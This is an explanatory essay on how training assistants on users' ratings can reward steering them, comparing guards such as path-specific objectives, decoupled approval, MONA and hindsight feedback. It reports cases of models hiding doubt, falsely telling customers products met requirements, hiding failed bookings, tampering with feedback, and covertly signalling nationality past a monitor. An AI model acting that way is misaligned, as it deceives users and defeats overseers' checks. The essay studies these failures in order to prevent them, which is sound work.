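The user's prior wishes seem a sensible guide. Most people with a broken spreadsheet would want to hear that a diagnosis is uncertain, so the confident reply goes against their wishes. The student's wishes are less clear. The student came to learn fractions but was sure of the answer and may have wanted the tutor to agree. A tutor who followed the wish for agreement would not correct the mistake.

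Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model the user as having a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how the user evaluates the AI's actions, and those actions can change θ. In their main example, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first values exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values more of it at +100. If the AI exposes him three times and Bob's values at the time determine each score, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI gains by converting him. The original Bob would score the same three exposures at −300, and the converted Bob at +300.

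Optimizing for Bob's original wishes protects him here. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wishes, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he later changes his mind by chance. Following someone's original wishes can also change the person. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI that serves his ambition will encourage him to become one, and he will then want to stop.

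Asking users to judge the assistant's influence afterwards may not separate good help from harmful steering. The student who now understands division is glad of the correction, but the converted Bob is glad too. So is the spreadsheet user, at least until the error returns, and that user never learns that the assistant had doubts. Carroll and colleagues think this standard would probably give an AI even more freedom to manipulate than counting the user's feelings at each moment, because it ignores every earlier objection. They also think it is close to what ordinary training on human feedback does, since people judge a reply after it has affected them.

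Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that used automated tools to keep the conversations private. In one group of about fifty cases, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or made other serious decisions because of them. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. In another group of about fifty, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it immediately, and some said, "It wasn't me."

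Later endorsement would therefore have identified many of the regretted messages but few of the false beliefs. The researchers could see regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so some users who held false beliefs may have changed their minds later. But people judge a change in their beliefs by the beliefs they now hold, and waiting longer doesn't always correct false ones.

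### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change. Each objective draws a different line between harmful steering and good help, and each has a serious flaw.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Often rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
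| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in early views, and can still change the user |
| Natural shifts | That of the person the user would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, one step at a time | Leaves immediate influence in place and weakens the system |
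| Privileged reward | That of one chosen "correct" version of the user | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user has a veto | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

The last of these is their own proposal, and the UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy π, meaning the AI's way of behaving, qualifies only if every version of the user expects to do at least as well as with an AI that does nothing:

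EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by the user in state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the qualifying policies, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version of the user without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version welcomes. But the original Bob vetoes exposure, so the AI must leave him alone. The student could also veto the lesson. Suppose the student who is sure the answer is 3 scores being corrected at −5, because it is embarrassing, but would score it at +20 after understanding. The AI then can't give the lesson, because the earlier student objects.

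The numbers alone don't determine which version should take priority. Suppose −100 stands for a child's dislike of the first month of piano practice and +100 for the pleasure of playing later. The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues also note that retelling their example can change the judgment, and conclude that the right objective may be impossible to identify from the mathematical structure alone. Somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

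Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations, and that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being, within limits on how it may change the user. One limit, inner coherence, assumes that people have layers of preferences, from passing wants to goals, identity and lasting values. It caps the conflict between the layers:

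Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D is the amount of conflict at time t given the user's situation sₜ, γ discounts later conflict, and ε is the most conflict that the system may cause. Another limit, reflective endorsement, rules out a course of events if the user would end up preferring an alternative that was readily available.

The tutor could satisfy both limits. Correcting the student briefly sets their wish to be right against their wish to learn, but they are glad of it afterwards. However, the confident spreadsheet reply also satisfies both, because a user who thinks the problem is solved feels no conflict and has nothing to regret. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI to help her eat healthily, but the AI has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her, and she ends up happily eating fast food. If the measure of conflict no longer includes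 her original commitment to health, the AI has made her more coherent by that measure.

Kanwal and Tran also call for limits on manipulation and for keeping users' beliefs accurate, and in these cases their framework would have to rely mostly on those limits. The framework is an outline that they haven't tested on a real system, and they don't set a value for ε.

### How the influence works

Recent work defines manipulation more by its method than by whose preferences win. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. By this definition, hiding a doubt to win approval is manipulation. But a tutor can do no harm by not mentioning that a question is meant to expose a contradiction. The definition could also miss a companion character who begs a user not to leave, since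 the character hides nothing about what it wants. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses how European law should define manipulation, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, from manipulation, which undermines the person's reasoning. This distinction is close to the remark by Krueger and colleagues about good arguments. It handles both cases well, because the student can check by counting the half pizzas, while the spreadsheet user can't scrutinize a doubt that the assistant never mentioned.

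A practical version is to ask whether the influence would still work if the user knew what the assistant knew. Telling the student why the tutor chose pizzas would change little. Telling the spreadsheet user about the 70% would matter more, since in the earlier example 30% of users asked for another answer when the assistant admitted its doubt, compared with 12% when it didn't. This version would miss some guilt trips, which can work even on people who recognize them. It would need a separate rule against pressure, particularly after someone has said they want to stop.

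Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. He is concerned that language models could deceive and manipulate on an unprecedented scale. An assistant that has learned to hide doubt can mislead everyone who uses it, while an overconfident colleague misleads only an office. This difference in scale may justify calling an assistant's unmentioned doubt manipulation, even if that seems harsh because colleagues leave out small doubts all the time.

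Judging harm by outcomes makes the verdict depend on luck. The same confident sentence about B4 leaves seventy users in a hundred with a working spreadsheet and misdirects the other thirty. Sharma and colleagues offer a more stable standard. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. The tutor moves the student toward an accurate belief. The assistant leaves all hundred users more certain than the evidence justifies, including the seventy for whom the fix works.

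This standard is harder to apply to values. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant that calls the forest scrubland has clearly misled them. But if they decide after a discussion that economic needs matter more than the forest, an observer may not be able to tell whether an argument persuaded them or the assistant pressured them.

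### What an incentive can tell us

The previous criteria apply to a reply or its effects, but we can also examine whether training gave the system a reason to influence the user. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the user's θ develop differently from how it would have with an AI that did nothing.

They prove that such incentives are common in a simple setting. The user has two possible states, and the AI can move them from one to the other, but they can't go back. If the average reward available in the new state is higher than the best available in the old one, then maximizing real-time reward over a long enough period always leads to influence. The theorem holds whether or not the new state is good for the user. A student who has finally understood fractions may thank the tutor more often for the rest of the course, which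 gives the tutor an incentive to teach well that has the same form as the incentive of Bob's AI.

An incentive to change people is a reason to inspect a system, but it doesn't prove that the system's behavior is harmful. A reply can also be harmful without such an incentive. For example, a model can fail to express uncertainty simply because it learned from confident text. Krueger and colleagues add that removing an incentive to change people is different from rewarding a system for keeping them the same, and usually better. A tutor rewarded for leaving students' opinions unchanged would have a reason to avoid correcting them.

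Some definitions also require intent, partly because European law refers to techniques used "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a proposal that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This test separates a systematic pattern from an accident without requiring a humanlike mind, but it is hard to apply by reading what a model writes about itself. When Williams and colleagues confronted one of their harmful models about tailoring its answers, it tended either to refuse to continue or to "admit" to tailoring them, and neither response is reliable evidence of what caused the behavior.

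### Comparing the label with an independent judgment

Developers can't ask every user what they would think if they knew everything, but they can look for signs of steering. One sign is that the label improves while independently judged quality doesn't. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap after t rounds of training is:

gap = (labelₜ − label₀) − (qualityₜ − quality₀)

Suppose the share of positive labels rises from 0.60 to 0.72 and the share of replies that experts judge correct rises from 0.70 to 0.73. The first increase is 0.09 larger than the second. That gap might come from a friendlier tone, which users may reasonably value. Developers can use such a gap to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that the model is steering users.

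Researchers have run versions of this test on trained models. Wen and colleagues found that paid evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 points while accuracy hardly changed. Williams and colleagues found that simulated users' ratings rose along with harm, as judged by a separate model. The test depends on the judge having information the user lacks. A judge can get that information by running the code or checking the booking system, but one that reads only the conversation may miss what the user missed. In Williams and colleagues' booking setting, the judge could see the failed tool calls but still missed the subtler steering.

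No developer appears to have published the gap for a live assistant over successive rounds of training. Sharma and colleagues come closest, because they compared ratings with an independent assessment of real conversations. They used an automated classifier to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs up more often than average.

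That result is worrying for anyone who trains on thumbs ratings, although it doesn't show that Claude earned the ratings by steering users. Users had often asked for what they got. For example, they asked for a moral verdict in nearly all the conversations flagged for distorted value judgments, and they rarely pushed back. The researchers say their finding could reflect people's real desire to defer. The classifier also wrongly flagged some conversations in which users were giving Claude orders as excessive deference to Claude.

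The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This coincided with the release of new Claude models, but different people may also have started giving feedback, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. A developer could easily repeat this part of the test before any user sees a reply.

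### Removing the request for approval

Another test is to remove one possible cause of a good label, such as a closing "Did that fix it?", from the replies shown to a random group of users, then compare their labels with those from users who saw the full replies. In the earlier example, that question raised the average label from 0.08 to 0.40 without changing the answer, so removing it would lower the average by 0.32.

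Deleting the line from old logs won't work, because users reacted to the full reply. A developer can rescore the shortened reply with a reward model, but this only measures what the reward model has learned to expect. The live test also needs to check whether users' problems were solved. If users solve fewer problems without the line, the question was useful. If they solve just as many, the extra 0.32 came from asking the question rather than from solving more problems. A developer can test expressions of doubt the same way, by restoring "I'm about 70% sure" to some replies and leaving it out of others.

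Nobody appears to have published this test with thanks or thumbs ratings on a general-purpose assistant. The closest is the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, which showed how much a companion's last message can affect a continuation label.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides weaker evidence about approval. The study varied the question asked of people comparing paths through a simulated environment. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" A version meant to favor one model of how people choose had no significant effect in the intended direction, and changing the question sometimes pushed people significantly toward a rival model. Wording can evidently change people's feedback, but its effect is hard to predict, so a developer would have to test each closing line on real users.

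### Comparing how the model treats different users

An assistant that steers only some people can look harmless on average, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did on standard tests. A more direct test is to send the same request with different stored profiles and compare the replies, as the researchers did with the two versions of Mateo.

It is hard to decide which differences between replies count as harmful steering. A good tutor explains fractions differently to a nervous beginner and a confident adult. But the truth of the answer, the warnings about serious risks and the admission of doubt when it matters shouldn't vary. Suppose the assistant admits its doubt about B4 to 70% of users whose profiles show that they check formulas, but to only 20% of those who usually trust it. Both groups need the warning, and the trusting group needs it more. A reviewer who can't see the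 profiles could mark whether each reply admits the doubt, which would keep the reviewer's own ideas about gullible people out of the result.

Choosing the profiles is a problem too, because the cue that triggers steering can be arbitrary, like the color of the objects in Williams and colleagues' profiles. They suggest that personalization gone wrong can look the same as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A developer could avoid guessing the cue by grouping real users by their past feedback, such as how often they reward agreement, and comparing the assistant's answers to the same questions across the groups.

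No published study appears to have tested whether a deployed assistant answers the same request differently depending on the user. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of user vulnerability and dependence generally went with a higher risk of distortion. But vulnerable people also bring different problems and ask for different things, so this pattern doesn't show that Claude would answer the same request differently for them.

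## Changing the training objective to remove the reward for steering

The tests described so far check a trained model for steering. A developer could instead change the score used in training so that steering no longer raises it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but none of the five papers discussed here involved training on live users' reactions. The scores below for replies A, B and C are therefore calculations on the spreadsheet example, not experimental results.

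Replies A and B are both wrong 30% of the time, but users notice all of A's errors and only a third of B's. Reply C is wrong 10% of the time, and users notice all of its errors. The expected label is 0.62 for A and 0.74 for both B and C. A good guard would remove B's advantage over A but keep C's.

### Scoring a reply as if it had not changed the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the word "delicate" for things that are both hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are one example. Nobody wants to write down which beliefs users should end up with, so the paper's method is meant to remove the system's reason to influence those beliefs at all.

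They draw a diagram with arrows running from the system's action, through its consequences, to the reward. The system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from the action to the reward. A path-specific objective cuts the paths that run through the delicate part. It gives an action the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had been as it would be under some default action. For a follow-up label, the score becomes:

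score(r) = Σᵤ P(u | r₀) × P(y = 1 | u)

This is the earlier formula for the expected label with the default reply, r₀, in place of r. The right-hand side no longer depends on the reply being evaluated, so every reply gets the same score. With A as the default, 30% of users notice an error, and A, B and C all score 0.62. B loses its advantage, but so does C, because a more accurate reply also gets its better label through its effect on the user. Similarly, a tutor gets no credit for teaching if the score assumes that the student still believes 6 ÷ ½ is 3.

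The designer can fix something narrower, such as the share of errors that users notice:

score(r) = 0.8 − 0.6 × (error rate of r) × (share of errors noticed under r₀)

| What the score holds fixed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the ordinary label) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The whole user state, as under A | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The share of errors noticed, as under A | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
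| The share of errors noticed, as under B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The third row gives the rewards we want. The fourth ranks the replies in the same order but rewards accuracy only a third as much, so the choice of default matters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set it: simulate what a trusted system would have done, use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes by itself, or freeze it at its starting value. Freezing would fail here because nobody has noticed an error in a reply they haven't read, so all three replies would score 0.80.

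Suppose the model starts out writing A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, and each round of training multiplies probabilities by exp(5 × score), as before. After five rounds on the ordinary label, it writes B 79% of the time and C 17%. With the third row's scores, it writes C 69% of the time and A and B about 15% each. A and B remain equally common because the objective no longer rewards concealment but doesn't reward openness either. A model that started with a habit of giving confident, unexplained answers would still write B more often than A.

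Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it by accident. They tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something the site could fairly try to win. All three defaults slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, whereas context swapping slowed the drift at first and increased it later. Interests still drifted under the defaults. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw.

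To calculate the third row, a developer also needs information that the logs don't contain, including which replies were wrong. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 B replies and find 300 wrong. Users reacted positively to 80% of the correct replies and 60% of the wrong ones. If the developer already knows that people who notice an error react positively 20% of the time, the share of users who noticed the errors must be (80 − 60) / (80 − 20), or one in three. The developer can then work out what B would have scored if everyone had noticed.

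The calculation gets harder over several turns. The score of a fifth reply might depend on a hypothetical user whose spreadsheet reflects the replies the assistant sent but whose beliefs reflect replies it didn't send. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't measure these effects beyond a single step, so developers would have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

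Someone also has to decide which paths are illegitimate. Hiding an error is an easy case, but a warm tone that leaves the user relieved, and so more likely to say thanks, is harder because some people would call the relief part of the help. The researchers describe deciding what counts as delicate as a complicated ethical decision, and the diagram doesn't settle it.

### Asking about an action that the system did not take

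If an action can corrupt the feedback on itself, one remedy is to collect feedback on another action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

Suppose an AI can tamper with the scoring system, which adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor enters next. The supervisor honestly gives 1 for real work and 0 for tampering. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and work earns 1, so the AI learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, if the AI tampers half the time, the extra 10 is added equally often to questions about work and questions about tampering. This raises both scores by 5 on average, so work earns 6 and tampering earns 5, which keeps the 1-point difference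 the supervisor intended.

The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the supervisor is asked about. It also assumes that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term consequences, because the system optimizes each answer myopically.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed differed substantially from the true feedback.

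| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. When the researchers penalized a new agent for setting it off, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter conversations. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval with myopic optimization, which cut the tampering rate from 78% to 18% even without decoupling. The approval signal was unrealistically good because it came from a network that had learned from the true rewards. Each result is also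 an average of only two training runs.

Now suppose the user is the only supervisor. The assistant sends A and asks the user to rate B. The user has to read B to rate it, so they see the same confident conclusion and still miss two in three errors. B still gets 0.74. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this self-aggrandizing because they raise the feedback on questions about themselves. Their guarantee doesn't cover such actions, which include any reply that hides its own faults from the person rating it.

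Decoupling would still remove some steering. If a flattering reply puts users in a generous mood, they give a higher rating to whichever reply they judge next, so training doesn't reward the flattery for that increase. Decoupling can't help when a reply influences its own rating through the rater reading it. Having a different user rate that reply wouldn't help either, because that user would see no more of the reasoning than the first one did.

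The judge therefore has to be someone the reply can't mislead. Suppose a reviewer opens the spreadsheet, works out the cause of the error, and gives 1 to a correct diagnosis and 0 to a wrong one. A, B and C then score 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. C's lead over A grows from 0.12 to 0.20, and B's lead over A disappears. With about sixty reviews of each reply, there is roughly a four in five chance of showing that C is better than B. No number of user labels could show this.

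Reviewing replies this way takes a lot of time. At five minutes a reply, a million replies would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly forty people working for a year. Reviewing one reply in a hundred would take about 830 hours. A developer could train a reward model on those reviews, but the assistant might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Shortening each review is also risky because the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

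Reviewers also know less than users about some things. They can check whether B4 caused the error, but not whether the explanation made sense to that user. Users' reactions contain this information, which is a reason to correct the label rather than abandon it. Uesato and colleagues add that it is hard in itself to judge an action nobody took, since the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed.

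### Penalizing changes in preferences

Few people would want a reviewer to mark a change in someone's tastes as wrong, the way a reviewer can with a diagnosis. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing the change with one that seems harmless.

They begin by training a model of the user on old logs of the items a recommender showed and the ones people chose. The model learns to infer a person's current preferences and predict how those preferences will change. Nobody observes preferences directly, so the researchers have to make an assumption about how preferences produce choices. They assume that people are exponentially more likely to pick an item the better it matches their preferences.

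Developers can then simulate the same people using a recommender that hasn't launched yet. To estimate how preferences would change "naturally", Carroll and colleagues simulate a recommender that shows items at random, which they admit only approximates having no recommender. Ideally they would know how someone's preferences would develop with full access to all content and unlimited capacity to consider it.

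The training objective then adds up three estimates of how much the user values the items they chose:

value to the user as they are now + ν₁ × value to the user as they were at the start + ν₂ × value to the user as they would naturally have become

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the other two versions of the user count. In the experiments, all three versions had equal weight. The simulated users had preferences that were easier to satisfy in some regions than in others, which gave the recommender an incentive to move them there. The table shows results for recommenders that trained directly on these simulated users. "Long-term" recommenders counted later engagement, while "myopic" ones didn't.

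| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by greatly changing users' preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The penalty fixed most of this. However, the summed score improved partly because the penalized recommenders were trained on it, and engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that sells advertising might not.

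A developer wouldn't have access to people's true preferences, so the researchers also trained and tested recommenders using only their model of the user. The ranking stayed the same, but the model overestimated the unpenalized long-term recommender's sum, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An overestimate like this could lead a developer to launch a harmful system.

Random replies from an assistant are a poor way to estimate how users' preferences would change naturally, because preferences don't naturally develop through conversations with a program that writes nonsense. A developer might instead study people who rarely use the assistant, although they probably differ from heavy users in other ways.

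The penalty also leaves B's score at 0.74 when B is judged by the user's original preferences, because B changes what the user notices, and the user wants a correct diagnosis both before and after reading the reply. The penalty suits slower changes better. In the earlier example, users check less after months of smooth answers, and reply A's average label rises from 0.62 to 0.74. The initial and natural versions of those users would still give A 0.62. With equal weights, the average of the three values is 0.66, compared with 0.62 if the assistant had left their habits alone.

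The reward for changing users has fallen from 0.12 to 0.04. Some remains because part of the objective still depends on users' current preferences, which the assistant can make easier to satisfy. Removing the reward completely would mean ignoring current preferences, and the assistant would then stop adjusting to people who had changed their minds for good reasons.

### Judging each reply in advance

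The method in *MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues, deals with steering that pays off in a later turn. It combines myopic training with a judge's forecast of how useful each step will be later:

score of a step = immediate reward + approval

The myopic part does not credit a flattering first reply for the better labels that later replies receive. The judge can still reward a first reply that asks a useful question, because it is easy to see how the answer will help later, but has no reason to approve of the flattery.

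Besides the programming test, the researchers had a language model assess invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewriting step.

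Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It summarized a Welsh applicant neutrally and an otherwise identical English one in more doubtful terms, then rejected the English one. The monitor almost never objected. With myopic training, the model scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application no longer affected its score. Both methods used the same rewards, so the myopic training caused the difference.

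The researchers then changed the source of the approval. A frozen copy of a model, whose weights no longer changed, read the summary and made the loan decision, and the result became the summary's score. The hidden signal returned when the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable decision, even though the copy could not learn to cooperate.

A user who reacts to a reply is in much the same position as the frozen copy. The user doesn't want to help the assistant exploit the label, but the assistant can still learn which wording gets a good reaction and be rewarded for using it. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of building approval by how safe they are. Near the safe end, an overseer predicts how useful a step will be without seeing what follows. At the least safe end, the overseer scores the whole observed outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement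 learning. A follow-up signal is an observed outcome, so a developer who used it as the approval would lose much of the protection.

It could still serve as the immediate reward, with a separate judge supplying the approval, but B would keep its advantage because that advantage arrives in the same step. The researchers recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. A developer could ask a reviewer to check the claim "B4 is the cause" separately from the rest of the reply, but then the reviewer, not the smaller step, would remove B's advantage.

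Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method may reduce performance, because the model can't learn a good strategy that the judge doesn't recognize as good. In January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems available then, for which they thought monitoring and correcting rewards would be enough. They intended it for much more capable systems whose plans people might not understand.

### Waiting for the consequences

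Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take almost the opposite approach and show the evaluator the consequences of the chatbot's advice. They argue that people who rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation are rating their own forecast of how its advice will turn out, and that the chatbot has shaped that forecast. Once the evaluator knows the consequences, the chatbot's optimism affects the rating less.

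Exposing people to bad advice to see what happens would be slow and unethical, so the researchers simulate the consequences. In their main setting, a simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products and decides what to buy. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the customer can't. A separate language model, which they call a world model, then reveals whether the product meets the requirement. Only after that, a simulated customer compares the chatbot's service with another. The world model's account of the product has to be independent of what the chatbot wrote, so that the chatbot can't influence what is revealed.

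Each outcome was scored by its value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a $1,000 product would have been enough scored 0.67.

One chatbot, based on Meta's Llama-2-7B, trained on 10,000 comparisons made immediately after the conversation. Simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of their purchases was −0.71. It had learned to falsely claim that products met requirements. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated consequences got a rating of 0.41, and its customers' purchases had a value of +0.18. The value was still +0.12 when the chatbot's own small model replaced the much larger world model.

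The researchers then tested two such chatbots on 200 real people. Both were Llama-3-8B models trained with a method that directly compares pairs of replies. Half the people talked to one chatbot and half to the other. Each person rated their chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
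|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ratings collected at the end of a chat can be unreliable. Two chatbots got almost the same score, even though one regularly misled its customers. An A/B test that used only these ratings would have missed the problem, although the later differences were far too large to be chance.

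The experiment favors the method in some ways. People can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, and before their second rating they received the same kind of information that the training had used. They also chose among invented products to meet requirements the researchers had given them, and their questions and the chatbot's answers were prepared in advance. Liang and colleagues accept that harder cases, in which consequences unfold in several stages, would need a more elaborate simulation.

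Their own theory shows why delay matters. It limits how far off a comparison of two chatbots can be if it counts only the first N steps of consequences instead of all of them. The limit is γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.05 after fifty steps but 3.1 after ten, out of a possible total of 10, so a short look ahead guarantees little.

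In the spreadsheet example, if a simulation shows users every error in the diagnosis before they react, A, B and C score 0.62, 0.62 and 0.74, the same as under a path-specific objective that holds the share of errors noticed at A's level. If the simulation reveals only half of the errors that B's users missed, those users notice two errors in three, and B scores 0.68. B's remaining advantage is proportional to the share of its errors that the simulation fails to reveal. Developers would need the most accurate simulations for the errors that are hardest to see.

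An assistant can also avoid consequences by persuading the user not to act. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If training works the same way, a chatbot that couldn't find a suitable product could earn a good rating by pleasantly talking the customer out of buying. The simulated assistant that hid failed bookings by discouraging people from booking shows that training can produce this behavior.

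*MONA* argues that hindsight feedback gives a system a reason to arrange the outcomes the evaluator will see, and cites the loan summaries as an example. Farquhar and colleagues would rather use judgments made in advance and deal with misleading single replies in other ways. Their objection is strong for an agent that takes many actions and can affect its own test results. It is weaker for a chatbot that answers a shopping question, because the chatbot can't change the television's resolution. But the chatbot can still change the customer's decision, and so affect which consequences the evaluator sees.

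### What each guard needs to know

The table gives the three replies' scores under each guard, assuming that reviewers and simulations reveal every error. The second and third columns together show how much information it takes to separate B from A.

| Guard | A, B, C | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62, 0.74, 0.74 | Users' reactions |
| Path-specific objective, with the share of errors noticed held at A's level | 0.62, 0.62, 0.74 | Which replies were wrong, how often users noticed, and which influence is illegitimate |
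| Decoupled approval from users | 0.62, 0.74, 0.74 | Users' ratings of replies that the assistant drafted but didn't send |
| Approval from an independent reviewer | 0.70, 0.70, 0.90 | The right answer |
| Penalty on preference shifts | 0.62, 0.74, 0.74 | How users' preferences would have changed otherwise |
| Myopic training with approval in advance | 0.62, 0.74, 0.74 | A judge's forecast of how each reply will help later |
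| Feedback after simulated consequences | 0.62, 0.62, 0.74 | What happens once the user acts on the reply |

The guards that remove B's advantage all require some knowledge of the spreadsheet. The others use only knowledge of users or forecasts of a conversation, so they can reduce slow or delayed influence but can't separate correct diagnoses from convincing ones. A developer could reasonably combine the two kinds, for instance by training myopically on labels corrected using a reviewed sample.

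Some tasks are easier to check than others. Software can easily confirm a booking or run a program. Checking a diagnosis in someone's private spreadsheet takes a person's time and the user's permission. For the user who wants to send an angry resignation letter, no reviewer knows the right answer, and a simulation of what happens next would rely on guesses about an employer the developer and the assistant don't know.
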